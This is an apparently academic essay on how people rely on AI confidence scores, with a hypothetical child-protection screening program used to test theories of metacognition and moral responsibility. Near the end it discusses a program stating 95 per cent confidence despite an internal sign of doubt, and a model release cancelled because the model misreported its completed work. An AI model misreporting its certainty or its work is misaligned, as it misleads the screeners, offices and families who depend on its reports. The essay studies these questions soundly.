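| Dana | 85% | 55% | 75% | 75% |
| Eli | 70% | 70% | 75% | 80% |

Dana gains nothing from seeing the program's confidence, because she should follow it either way. Eli should follow it when it reports 90 per cent and ignore it when it reports 60. In general, let $w_c$ be the share of cases in which the program reports confidence $c$, $m_c$ the program's accuracy in those cases and $h_c$ the person's. The best accuracy that the person can reach by using the score to decide whom to follow is

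$$\sum_c w_c\max(m_c,h_c),$$

which is higher than the program's own accuracy only if $h_c$ is greater than $m_c$ for at least one level of confidence.

A screener may be more like Eli, because she sometimes has information that the tool lacks, such as that the caller is in a custody battle. Zhang and colleagues tried to create this situation by withholding marital status from the program and telling participants that they had this extra fact. This did not significantly change how often participants chose the program, but the program was almost as accurate without marital status, at 83 per cent compared with 84 per cent in earlier tests. The experiment therefore leaves open how much a score would help someone with important knowledge of her own.

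Even Eli would fall well short of the perfectly calibrated reliance that Dorsch and Deroy describe, because a confidence of 90 per cent means that one answer in ten is wrong but doesn't show which one.

Dorsch and Deroy's other source is *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022). Its 1,224 participants predicted, with a program's help, whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their partners again. Some participants saw the program's predictions with confidence scores between 50 and 80 per cent, while the rest saw higher scores for the same predictions. Those who saw higher scores thought the predictions were more likely to be right, but they were not reliably more willing to follow them.

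Information about the program's overall record had more influence on what participants did. Some heard that the program had been 90 per cent accurate in earlier tests, and others heard 60 per cent. Among participants whose program was right in 11 of the first 20 cases, those who heard the higher figure were 5.5 percentage points more likely to switch to its prediction when they had initially disagreed. After those 20 cases, participants learned how many the program had got right, and this then had more effect than the program's confidence on whether they followed its predictions. Rechkemmer and Yin suspect that participants made too much of such a short record.

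According to Dorsch and Deroy, this study shows that reliability scores affect belief as long as they are well calibrated. But high scores also raised belief by about 7 percentage points in the program that was right about only 11 of the first 20 cases. Participants could not have known that its scores were inflated, because they had not yet learned how it had done. A high score can evidently persuade people whether or not it is accurate. Each participant saw only high scores or only low ones, so the experiment cannot show how well people would distinguish an 80 from a 20 on the same screen.

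Some evidence is more favourable to Dorsch and Deroy. In *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms*, 130 participants monitored a program that sorted images. The participants did better when the program's confidence scores were calibrated than when the scores were always high. This is good evidence that misleading scores do harm, but it doesn't show that an accurate score is better than none.

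Explaining the figures better may not be enough either. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that familiar analogies could help people understand a system's accuracy, but that this understanding did not necessarily lead them to rely on the system more appropriately or make better decisions with it.

People can also rely on a program too little. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants were told that a program had been right about 76 per cent of the time. After seeing its answers, they were right only 49.8 per cent of the time, so most of them would probably have done better to copy it. When they also saw explanations of the answers, they were more confident but no more accurate, at 48.8 per cent. The test statistics suggest that only about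 27 people took part, so the exact figures may not mean much.

Dorsch and Deroy's rule about language concerns the word people use for a good system, which none of these experiments varied. In a 2025 study, Dorsch and Deroy examined how the labels "trustworthy" and "reliable" affect people's evaluation and acceptance of AI in cars. The study bears on their fear that the word "trustworthy" encourages misplaced moral judgements. But a driver who accepts a car's AI more readily may do so both when it is right and when it is wrong. Testing whether either label improves reliance would require comparing how often drivers follow the car's good and bad decisions.

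### What people infer from a chatbot's words

Chatbots usually don't score their own reliability unless asked, so people have to judge it from what the chatbots write. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied how well people do this. They used three models that are now old, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and measured each model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. In the first experiment, 122 participants read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated how likely the answer was to be right.

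When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models' own confidence was higher for the right one 75 to 78 per cent of the time. The participants' estimates were higher for the right one only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 for guessing. The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but little of it reached the participants.

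In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues changed the explanations and showed them to 179 other people. Participants gave lower estimates when an explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". They also gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A chatbot that gives long explanations may therefore seem more reliable than it is.

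To simulate a chatbot whose wording matched its confidence, the researchers then kept only the responses in which the participant had happened to see "not sure" when the model's confidence was low, or "sure" when it was high. In this selection, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But in the multiple-choice tests, where participants also had to choose an answer themselves, their choices were no more accurate.

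Most of these participants were not experts, and they chose the model's answer in 82 per cent of cases. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on about 39 per cent of the same questions. They were in much the same position as Dana, since learning that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much without a better one to replace it.

A caseworker can do more than accept a program's answer or replace it with her own. She can request the school records, call a doctor or ask a colleague to look at the file. In the earlier example of System B, rechecking the 20 flags with the lowest confidence scores would have uncovered 16 of the program's 20 mistakes. Experiments that allow people only the first two choices may therefore underestimate the value of a reliability score, which could be most useful for deciding which cases to check more closely.

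### Whether people would heed the warnings

A confidence score can prompt someone to look more closely only if she is still paying attention. If the tool reports low confidence in one case out of 50 and a screener handles ten cases a day, she will typically see one warning in a five-day week. She has little reason to question the score the rest of the time, so she may miss the warning.

In *The Role of Digital Literacy in Maintaining Autonomy in AI Decision-Support*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) compare this with self-driving cars. Drivers are supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary, but because the car seldom makes mistakes, they tend to stop paying attention and react more slowly.

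They also worry that people who work with AI will lose some of their own metacognitive competence, meaning the ability to detect their errors and allow for uncertainty, partly because it is often hard to see when such a system has failed and partly because people lose skills they no longer use. A screener who has accepted the tool's assessments for years may become worse at assessing families and at telling when her own assessment is unreliable. If the tool then warns that its assessment may be wrong, she may not be able to rely on her own judgement instead.

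Sass suggested that better estimates of uncertainty, together with explanations and professional training, could help prevent this. Buijsman and colleagues agree that such measures may be useful but think the suggestion puts too much of the burden on users. For example, an office might train its staff to question doubtful scores but then reward them for closing cases quickly. Buijsman and colleagues accept that it is an open question whether people will ignore warnings about uncertainty as drivers ignore the road. People might heed the warnings if they have enough training and time to think.

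They would prefer designers to give people work that keeps them alert. For example, a system that is usually confident could decide the easy cases and pass the others to a person. The screener would then see only cases that needed her attention, so a doubtful score would no longer be a rare interruption.

If people reviewed only the doubtful cases, the system's confident mistakes would be harder to catch. System B was 95 per cent confident in 80 of its flags, and four of those were wrong. Those four mistakes would go unnoticed if nobody looked at the 80. The Allegheny tool might also be very confident about a family who were the target of retaliation reports, because repeated allegations raise its scores. A person who looked at the file might see at once that the reports were retaliatory. A screener who saw only doubtful cases could also forget what an ordinary case looks like.

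An office could test how serious these problems are by mixing old cases with known outcomes into its screeners' daily work. If the screeners caught fewer of the tool's mistakes when warnings were rare, that would support the objection from attention. If they caught fewer each year even when warnings were common, they would probably be losing skills.

### Metacognition in the person who relies

Dorsch and Deroy focus mainly on what a machine should report about itself. But Eli could use the program's confidence only because he knew how likely he was to be right without it. If he thought he was right 95 per cent of the time, he would always ignore the program and be right in 70 per cent of cases. If he thought he was right only half the time, he would always follow it and be right in 75 per cent. He reaches 80 per cent only if he has a reasonable idea of his own ability.

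People seem to use their own confidence in this way, whether or not it is accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants reported their confidence before seeing the program's answer. Each additional point of confidence reduced the odds that they would adopt a conflicting answer by about 42 per cent. This is sensible for people who tend to be confident when they are right, but it leads others to ignore good advice when they are wrong.

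Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that when people had no information about a program's accuracy, their reliance on it depended on how often it agreed with them in cases where they felt sure. Someone who was confidently wrong about a certain kind of family might therefore rely on a tool because it made the same mistake.

Some philosophers think that the best kind of trust requires metacognition. Muntean's (2019) *A Metacognitive Approach to Trust and a Case Study* discusses the view of J. Adam Carter, who distinguishes two levels of trust. At the first level, a person trusts competently and the other does what she trusted him to do. At the second, she is also guided by a competent awareness that her trust is likely to succeed. Two screeners might both follow every confident score in a week when all of those scores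 are right, one out of habit and the other after checking each case for signs of a custody battle. They would make the same decisions, but only the second would have noticed if following the tool had been a mistake.

Muntean's own proposal places most of the requirements on the agent that people trust. The idea is that it is rational to trust an agent if taking its confidence into account improves the accuracy of its picture of the world and of its actions. In simplified form, where $e$ is the evidence behind an answer and $c$ is the agent's confidence in it, the condition is

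$$P(\text{right}\mid e)\le P(\text{right}\mid e,c).$$

If this condition applies to each answer separately, it gives the wrong result for low confidence. System B's flags were right 80 per cent of the time overall. Learning that B was 95 per cent confident in a flag would raise the probability that the flag was right, but learning that B was 20 per cent confident would lower it. A low score would then count against trusting B, although it gives the screener the warning she needs. The condition is more plausible if it concerns what the agent does with its confidence. Muntean thinks a system with little confidence in an answer should report that it cannot classify the case. Such a system would make fewer mistakes in the answers it gave.

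Carter's condition seems more relevant to the screener, because no report from the tool can guarantee that she will use it well. One could also accept the condition but call her attitude reliance instead of trust, since the condition concerns competence, not anyone's moral motives.

Under Dorsch and Deroy's proposal, only the screener sees how reliable the score is, so families cannot use that information themselves. A mother has to hope that the screener will question a doubtful score, even late on a Friday when nobody would find out if she didn't. If the screener couldn't be bothered, the mother would have reason to feel let down, much as Baier's friend does when nobody wakes her.

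## Which kind of metacognition moral responsibility requires

The screener who ignores a doubtful score late on a Friday is to blame, although nothing is wrong with her ability to doubt. Another screener might miss the same warning because she was ill, or because she thought she never made mistakes, and we would judge these cases differently. So the way people monitor their own thinking affects whether others can fairly blame them. This doesn't show that every responsible agent must monitor its own thinking. If it must, feelings of uncertainty like those that guide toddlers might be enough, or it might have to represent its beliefs as beliefs. Whether responsibility requires such monitoring, and which kind, depends on which condition of responsibility one considers.

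### Control

Fischer and Ravizza (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, treat the freedom that responsibility requires as a form of control. They explain this control in terms of the process that produces an action, which they call the action's mechanism. The mechanism must be the agent's own and must respond to reasons.

Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, describe what this response involves. Receptivity is the ability to recognise reasons, and reactivity is the ability to act on them. Someone who pays $50 for a concert ticket shows some receptivity if she would have recognised a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it. But something would be wrong if she would not have recognised $6 million as too much. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require her to recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, and some of them must be moral reasons.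 They are less strict about reactivity, requiring only one possible situation in which the same mechanism operates and she does otherwise because she recognises a sufficient reason to. A thief who knows why he should not steal, but seldom lets that stop him, can therefore be responsible.

Responding to a reason doesn't require metacognition when the reason is a fact about the world, such as the price of a ticket or another person's pain. A driver who brakes for a child responds to a reason without thinking about her own mind.

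Todd and Tognazzini doubt that Fischer and Ravizza's conditions are sufficient. They imagine Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony can recognise anyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably cannot recognise yours. He seems to meet the conditions, yet Todd and Tognazzini think he isn't responsible for slapping you. One repair they consider is to require that an agent be able to recognise the reason that actually counted against the action.

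If Tony had noticed that he never minds hurting you, he could have made it a rule to keep his hands to himself around you. We might then blame him for not making that rule, even though he still did not see your pain as a reason. Metacognition can extend control to cases where someone's ordinary responses fail, although control does not depend on metacognition here.

The requirement that the mechanism be the agent's own is more demanding. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, which includes seeing themselves as fair targets of reactions such as resentment. A feeling of uncertainty would not give an agent that view of itself. Philosophers who explain control by responsiveness alone do not need this requirement.

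Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, has a different worry about control. The beliefs and desires behind a machine's choices come from its designers, so he compares the machine to a victim of covert manipulation. Better self-monitoring would not remove this worry, because a woman whose goals someone had secretly implanted might still monitor her progress towards them accurately. He allows that a machine might be free enough to be responsible if its design were sufficiently abstract.

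### Knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) discusses a case in which John presses a button in a gym and starts the treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. It seems that to blame John, we have to suppose he knew what he was doing, what might follow, and that the act was wrong or at least had the features that made it wrong. If he thought the button was a light switch, he has an excuse. Some philosophers add that he must have believed he could do something else.

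These beliefs are about the button, Mary and what John might do, not about John's own beliefs, so a person could meet the ordinary knowledge condition without metarepresentation.

However, John may be to blame for his ignorance. Suppose he threw away the equipment booklet without reading it when he started work at the gym. *Ethics of ignorance* (Wieland, 2020) contrasts two views about such cases. Volitionists think John is culpable for his ignorance only if he was aware that he had to inform himself better. Attributionists think he is culpable whenever his ignorance is due to a lack of moral concern. If the volitionists are right, John is culpable only if he realised that throwing away the booklet might leave him ignorant of something important, which requires thinking about his own knowledge. For attributionists, it may be enough that he cared too little about the people who would use the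 treadmill.

Volitionism leads to a regress. If John did not realise that he ought to read the booklet, he is to blame for throwing it away only if he was also to blame for that ignorance. We then have to look for a still earlier act, and so on until we find one that he knew was wrong when he did it. Volitionists suspect that such acts are rare and conclude that we are often mistaken to blame people who acted in ignorance. Most philosophers think this conclusion shows that the argument is flawed.

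One way to resist it is to require less awareness for blame. Alexander Guerrero argues that people can be blameworthy for doing something they are unsure is permissible. On his view, John might be to blame if he pressed the button while thinking that pressing it could well be wrong. That thought is about the action and its risks, so he could have it without monitoring his own thinking.

### Care

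Self-monitoring matters more when we blame people for carelessness. In his essay *The Ethics of Belief*, the Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford imagines a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. The shipowner doubts that the ship is seaworthy, but he tells himself that it has survived many storms and puts his doubts out of his mind. By the time it sails, he sincerely believes that it is safe. It sinks, and everyone on board drowns. Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of their deaths because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had. Clifford adds that the shipowner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

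In Nelson and Narens's terms, the shipowner's monitoring worked but he misused his control. His doubts gave him a reason to have the ship inspected, but he got rid of them instead. If he had never had doubts, we would want to know why, and we might excuse him if a competent inspector had just told him the ship was sound.

A language model might also give a confident answer despite an internal signal of uncertainty. But if it does so because its developers trained it to sound confident, it has not persuaded itself to ignore the uncertainty. Comparing it to the shipowner would require showing that the model itself had some part in suppressing the signal.

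People can also be negligent without having felt any doubt. In an example from George Sher, Alessandra leaves the family dog in her van on a hot day while she collects her children from school. This usually takes a few minutes, but a dispute at the school keeps her there for hours. She forgets the dog and later finds it unconscious. Alessandra did not stifle a doubt, and nothing suggests that she didn't care about the dog.

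Some philosophers think Alessandra is still to blame, because she could and should have remembered. Samuel Murray thinks people have a capacity for "vigilance", which brings relevant considerations to mind when they need them. This resembles procedural metacognition. A nagging sense of having forgotten something could have sent her back to the van, even if she had no concept of memory. But this capacity is not enough for responsibility, because an alarm on her phone could have done the same job, and nobody would have blamed the phone for failing to ring.

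Neil Levy and Matthew Talbert suspect that we blame people like Alessandra because the bad outcome leads us to assume they did not care enough. Murray and colleagues tested what people respond to in cases of forgetting and found that blame depended mainly on whether the person had an adequate opportunity to remember, not on how much she seemed to care. Levy and Talbert could still say that such blame is unfair, because this is evidence only about how people blame.

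### Answerability

A common explanation of why people are responsible and animals are not is that people can step back from their thoughts and actions, decide how these should be, and change them. Hieronymi (2013), in *Reflection and Responsibility*, thinks this explanation is confused, because reflecting on something does not give one control over it. Her example is a creature imagined by Kant that can contemplate its own happiness while instinct controls its movements. To have control, the creature would also need the ability to change what it contemplates. But changing oneself on purpose is an intentional action, so it can't explain why we are responsible for intentional actions.

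Hieronymi argues that a woman is responsible for her dog's behaviour because she can affect it through her actions and others rightly expect her to. She cannot be responsible for all her actions in this way, because she would need a further action to affect each one.

Hieronymi holds that acting intentionally involves settling a question. A caseworker who sends an investigator to a family has settled the question of whether to send one, and her colleagues can ask for her reasons. She can reply that the family's son has missed three weeks of school. That reason is about the boy, and she could act on it without examining her own thinking. If Hieronymi is right, an agent can be answerable without metacognition. Angela Smith's view has a similar consequence. She thinks that forgetting a friend's birthday can be blameworthy if it reveals too little concern, although the person who forgets may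 not have been monitoring their own thinking.

Responding to criticism sometimes requires metarepresentation. If a colleague tells the caseworker that the school was closed for those three weeks, she can just correct her belief about the school. But if he says that she always assumes the worst about families on that estate, taking him seriously requires her to think about her own judgement and consider that it might be biased. An agent without metarepresentation could be answerable for many decisions but could not understand this kind of objection to them.

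*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) proposes the stricter condition that moral behaviour belongs to an agent only if the agent can attribute it to itself and revise it. Hieronymi would ask why reflecting on a judgement should make it more one's own than forming it did. The caseworker's decision was hers before anyone criticised it. Her ability to reconsider it seems to affect how well she can answer for it, and perhaps how we should treat her if she refuses to reconsider.

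According to *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), most philosophers think AI agents have no real goals and therefore cannot be expected to justify what they do. On Hieronymi's account, what matters is whether a machine settles questions for reasons. A machine that accurately reported its own processing might still not do this.

### Awareness of one's own action

Even if an agent does not have to reflect on its judgements, it may have to know that it is the one acting. Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that if someone asks a man why he is ringing a bell, and he replies that he didn't know he was ringing it, he was not ringing it intentionally.

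John Perry gives an example of what such a man lacks. He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that the bag was his own. He had known that some shopper was making a mess, but he stopped to deal with the bag only when he could think "I am making a mess". Philosophers call this a first-person or *de se* representation. David Lewis argued that no amount of other information can replace it. He imagined two gods, one living on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, who each know every fact about their world, including where both gods live, but don't know which of the two they are.

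First-person representation may be the main reason why people hesitate to hold machines responsible. The argument runs as follows:

1. A responsible agent must control its actions and be aware, or easily able to become aware, of what it is doing, whether it is right, what may follow and what else it could do.
2. Machines could have the necessary control. We recognise that someone is drowning because she shouts and waves her arms, and a machine can detect these signs and call for help.
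3. Machines could also have most of the awareness. A state can count as a belief if the machine draws inferences from it and uses it to guide action. The machine could predict the results of different actions, and learn from feedback which actions are right in which circumstances.
4. A responsible agent must also represent its action as its own, and having a name or description for itself is not enough for this.
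5. Many philosophers explain first-person representation by appeal to conscious experience.
6. If they are right, machines can be responsible only if they are conscious.

The argument doesn't show that machines cannot be responsible, because the explanation in the fifth step is controversial. Some philosophers try to explain first-person representation without consciousness, for example by how it helps a living thing maintain itself. A machine that maintained itself might then have it too. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever doubt that first-person representation is a special kind of representation. If they are right, this reason for not holding machines responsible fails. We can't settle the matter without a satisfactory theory of first-person representation, which we don't have.

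Véliz would reject the third step, because she thinks nothing can be a reason for a being without feelings. The fourth step is also less clear than it looks. Suppose a child-protection office runs ten copies of the agent that writes its case summaries, and sends them all a message that copy 7 must stop opening sealed records. Copy 7 stops, because its program compares the number in the message with its own assigned number. This comparison changes its behaviour much as Perry's discovery changed his. One could object that copy 7 has only a label and does not know that the label refers to *itself*. But then one should explain what more Perry gained by thinking "I". If the answer is that he was conscious of being someone, the argument rests on the assumption that first-person thought requires consciousness.

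A person can be aware of their own action without metarepresentation. The thought "I am making a mess" is about oneself, but not about one's beliefs. In *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*, Roessler discusses a related distinction, drawn by the philosopher Matthew Boyle, between a basic self-awareness that is part of the nature of human minds and a further capacity for reflection. Confidence scores do not show that a system has either, since the models Kadavath and colleagues tested could judge an answer without recognising it as their own.

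### Four cases

Self-monitoring is not sufficient for moral responsibility. Hampton's macaques skipped memory tests that they were likely to fail, which on Proust's account shows procedural metacognition. Suppose that whenever one of them skips a test, a second monkey goes hungry. We would not blame the first monkey, even if its sense of what it remembered became perfectly accurate. It responds to reasons such as the chance of a reward, but it shows no sign of recognising the other monkey's hunger as a moral reason, as Fischer and Ravizza's theory would require.

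Suppose that one of Proust's toddlers, who ask for help when they are unsure, empties a cup of juice into a laptop. Her parents may be annoyed, but they won't think she has wronged them. Courtenage attributes this to children's lack of full knowledge of harm. Another explanation is that the child cannot yet represent beliefs. But a six-year-old who understands that people can be mistaken is not fully responsible either, and parents usually raise their expectations gradually as children grow up. Metarepresentation may be one of several things a child has to acquire before she is fully responsible.

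A skilled but overconfident surgeon has performed an operation 200 times, and 16 of her patients (8 per cent) had serious complications, compared with 12 per cent at similar hospitals. She remembers her successes more easily than the complications, and she tells patients that the risk is about 1 per cent. One patient, who could safely have waited, agrees to the operation and suffers a complication. The surgeon may have operated perfectly, but she misled him about the risk, and she could have looked up her results at any time.

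William FitzPatrick would say that the surgeon's ignorance is culpable if it comes from a vice such as overconfidence and she could reasonably have been expected to overcome it. Levy's objection to this kind of view is that people with such vices do not see them as vices, so they have no reason of their own to change. That seems too generous to the surgeon. She can see that she should check a figure before giving it to a patient even if she does not think she is overconfident. If the hospital had given her false records, however, we would excuse her, even though she would feel just as certain. Whether she is to blame for failing to monitor herself depends partly on what she could have done about it.

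To correct her confidence, she must also be able to think that her belief about her own results may be false. So we can blame her for this kind of overconfidence only if she has the capacity for metarepresentation, though she need not have used it.

Some people who lose part of their vision after a stroke do not notice the loss. Suppose a man in this condition drives home and hits a cyclist on his left, where he can no longer see. If nobody had told him about the loss and he had no other reason to suspect it, he isn't to blame. Alvarez and Littlejohn note in *When Ignorance is No Excuse* that few philosophers dispute that ignorance of the facts excuses people who are not at fault for it. The driver's self-monitoring has failed, but he is still a moral agent and could be responsible for other things he does that day.

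Suppose that a doctor had shown him the results of an eye test. If his illness prevented him from believing her, he may still have an excuse. If he believed her and drove anyway, he is to blame, even though his sight still felt normal to him. He could think, "It seems to me that I can see everything, but I can't." Metarepresentation allows him to overrule a misleading feeling with what someone else has told him. He might then adapt by asking his wife to drive, much as an agent with Fleig-Goldstein's meta-reflective capacity adapts to its constraints. A program with poor internal signals could likewise become safer by using what its developers had learned about its mistakes, but this alone would not make it responsible, because it might still not meet the other conditions.

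### The argument from self-doubt

In *Dubito Ergo Sum*, Dörfler and Cuthbert (2024) suggest that doubting oneself is a necessary part of morality, and conclude that AI cannot be a moral agent because it cannot doubt itself. They present the paper as an exploration and do not think it settles the matter.

The idea is partly right, because someone who could never think that she might be wrong could not accept the criticism that her judgement was biased, or correct her confidence as the surgeon should have. But doubting oneself can mean at least three things. If it means having low confidence in an answer, many programs can already do it. If it means feeling uneasy, Dörfler and Cuthbert would have to explain why a moral agent needs the feeling, since the patient who believed his doctor shows that people can question their own abilities without it. If it means representing one's own judgement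 as possibly false, some kinds of responsibility more plausibly require it, but the experiments on language models have not settled whether a machine could do this.

Dörfler and Cuthbert also need to distinguish the ability to doubt from actual doubt. A fanatic who never questions his cause can be responsible for killing people in its name, so responsibility cannot require actual doubt. They could say that he was able to doubt and failed to. They would then have to show that machines lack this ability, which is harder than showing that machines rarely use it.

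## Who is responsible when a self-reporting system fails

If a machine cannot be responsible for its mistakes, someone else may have to answer for them, and it is not always clear who. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that there is a growing "responsibility gap". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view as saying that it becomes less reasonable to hold people responsible for what computer systems do as the systems grow more complex and people have less direct control over them. If the machines are not responsible either, nobody is responsible for their mistakes.

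Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in 2007. He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers did not choose the target, the commanding officer did not order the attack, and nobody can punish the machine because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone be responsible for the deaths.

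This differs from the problem of "many hands", in which several people contribute to a harm and it is hard to tell who is responsible for what. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a badly designed interface and exaggerated claims about the machine's reliability. Leveson and Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any one person.

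A reliability report mainly affects what people know. Someone who reads that a rating has only a 20 per cent chance of being right cannot later say she had no reason to doubt it. But the report gives nobody more control over how the program reaches its ratings.

Suppose a company sells a screening program to a child-protection office. The program flags a family as high risk and gives a probability that the flag is right. A screener reads this and opens an investigation. The mother works at a nursery, which suspends her when it hears about the investigation, and she loses her job. The investigator then finds that her children are well cared for. Who should answer to the mother depends on what the program reported and why.

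### The program reports 20 per cent

The screener knew that the flag was probably wrong, but she may still have been right to act on it. Let $p$ be the chance that the children are neglected, $L$ the harm of leaving neglected children without help, and $C$ the harm of investigating a family needlessly. Investigating does less expected harm than doing nothing if

$$pL>(1-p)C.$$

When $p$ is 0.2, this holds if $L$ is more than four times $C$, and many people would think it is.

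The screener is answerable either way, because the mother can fairly ask for her reasons. The screener might reply that one chance in five was too high to ignore and that she had no quicker way to check. She is to blame if she could easily have called the school first, or if she never looked at the figure.

A reliability report can fairly move responsibility from the developer to a screener who goes ahead despite a clear warning, if she had the time and authority to do otherwise. If her office told her to investigate every flag, or gave her two minutes for each file, the office is more responsible than she is. The developer should also have checked that screeners would notice and understand the reliability figure. One Therac-25 operator missed the signs of an overdose because she had become used to cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. The screening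 program gave an accurate warning, so even someone who thinks that machines can be blameworthy has no reason to blame it.

Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. AIhub adds that such people correct the system's mistakes, while the system gets the credit for being reliable. A screener might quietly discard forty of the system's bad flags and become known only for the one she acted on. The office could prevent this by recording her corrections.

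### The program reports 95 per cent, but the figure is out of date

Suppose that local schools have changed how they record absences since the developer tested the program, and that flags reported with 95 per cent confidence are now right only 60 per cent of the time. The screener could not have discovered this from one family's file.

She may have thought the flag looked odd but assumed the program knew better. It would be harsh to blame her much for that. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 passengers, after mistaking it for a military aircraft. The crews of two nearby warships had identified it correctly, but their captains did not object because they thought the cruiser's sophisticated Aegis system gave its crew information they lacked.

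The office was in a better position to notice the problem, because it learns what its investigators find. Suppose it had checked the last 20 flags with a confidence of 95 per cent and found that eight were wrong. If the 95 per cent figure were still accurate and the mistakes were independent, the chance of eight or more would be about one in 350,000, so a clerk with a spreadsheet could have seen that something had changed.

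The developer would know how to correct the figure but may never see the results of the investigations. The office and the developer could therefore each say that the other should have checked. One answer is that anyone who publishes a reliability figure has a duty to keep it accurate. A company that uses the figure to sell its program invites offices to rely on that figure, so it should ask them for their results or tell them when the figure expires. The offices should in turn send their results.

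How much blame they deserve also depends on how long the problem has lasted. Holly Smith uses the term "benighting omission" for a failure to find something out that later causes one to act in ignorance. If the schools changed their records last week, there may have been no such omission, but if they changed them a year ago, there almost certainly was.

The program is not to blame. Even on Fleig-Goldstein's account, which allows machines to be accountable, a program that cannot adapt to the new records is not competent enough to be blamed.

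### The program reports 95 per cent, and the figure is accurate

Now suppose that the developer's tests are up to date and that flags of this kind are right 95 times in 100, but the mother's is one of the other five. Nobody could have known that her flag was wrong, but the error rate was foreseeable, so she can ask the office why it accepts that rate. If the office has a good answer, nobody is to blame for the loss of her job.

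"Strange errors" are harder to foresee. They result from features of the input that people would not notice or would think irrelevant, and they seem wildly wrong to anyone who knows the truth. In a well-known example, researchers made a tiny change to a photograph of a panda, and an image classifier then labelled it a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence. The philosopher Paul Humphreys imagined a man called Roger who is almost always right about which photographs show cubes, but occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. Knowing how often Roger is wrong does not let us predict how bad his mistakes will be, and a confidence figure has the same limitation even if it is perfectly calibrated.

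Some philosophers argue that nobody may be to blame for the harm a strange error causes. We have no general theory of strange errors, so nobody could have found out in advance what they would be, and blameless ignorance is an excuse. They therefore recommend compensation that does not depend on finding someone to blame.

They do not think this excuses everyone. Developers and hospitals know that strange errors happen, even if they cannot predict them, and are culpable if they ignore the risk or hide it from patients. Humphreys suggested limiting how strange a system's mistakes can be by accepting only systems whose output $g(x)$, for any input $x$, stays within an agreed distance $\delta$ of the truth. However, no number of tests could prove that a system always stays within the limit, and the rule might exclude a system that makes fewer mistakes than its rivals.

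Accurate confidence figures make a compensation scheme for ordinary mistakes easier to plan. If the office acts on 400 flags a year, each with a confidence of 95 per cent, it should expect to investigate 20 families wrongly. Paying each of them $5,000 would cost $100,000, or $250 per flag. If the flags were right only 60 per cent of the time, the office would owe money to 160 families, and it could tell from the $800,000 bill that the confidence figure was out of date. If the developer had to pay part of the bill, it would have a reason to check whether the figure was still accurate.

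Money might not satisfy a mother who wants someone punished. John Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for cases where a victim wants retribution but cannot identify anyone who deserves it. If everyone involved acted well, the mother may have to give up her wish for punishment, but she still needs an income.

### The program reports 95 per cent despite an internal sign of doubt

The experiments on language models suggested that a system can state high confidence even when its internal activity contains signs that it may be wrong. Suppose engineers examine how the program processed the mother's file and find a pattern that usually accompanies mistakes, which neither the screener nor the office could have seen.

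The developer might have known about the pattern. If it did, but trained the program to sound certain because customers preferred certainty, it deceived the office and deserves most of the blame. If it could have looked for such patterns and did not, it was negligent. It has an excuse if nobody yet had a reliable way to detect them.

Developers can make accurate self-reporting a condition of releasing a system. OpenAI scrapped the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding problems in internal tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told Live Science (*Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*) that the model fell short partly in how it reported its completed work to users.

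Bioethics Today's *Computer Says* argues that a medical AI system that consistently avoids claiming too much can be called epistemically humble in a derivative sense, although it has no consciousness or moral agency. One could call the screening program dishonest in the same sense, meaning that it behaves like a dishonest person. That would be a reason to repair it and to ask its developer how it came to behave that way.

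To blame the program itself, the engineers would need evidence that it represented the pattern as a doubt about its own answer and aimed to conceal that doubt. Blaming it is most tempting in this case because it resembles a colleague who hides her doubts, but a dishonest colleague knows that she is unsure and wants other people to think otherwise. A program without that knowledge and aim is more like a car with a loose wire behind its warning light. Even if the engineers found such evidence, the developer would still have to explain why it sold the program, just as a firm may have to answer for an employee who lies to its customers.

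### Collective accountability

The out-of-date figure is perhaps the best argument for collective accountability, which Dorsch, Moll and Deroy call for in the subtitle of their forthcoming paper. The office had the results of its investigations but perhaps nobody who could analyse them, while the developer had statisticians but no results. Each therefore had a partial excuse, even though together they had everything they needed to prevent the harm.

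In his work on complicity, Christopher Kutz says people can be seriously blameworthy for their part in a larger wrong, even if nothing they did directly was very bad. An engineer who skips one routine check, knowing that her colleagues skip theirs too, may be an example.

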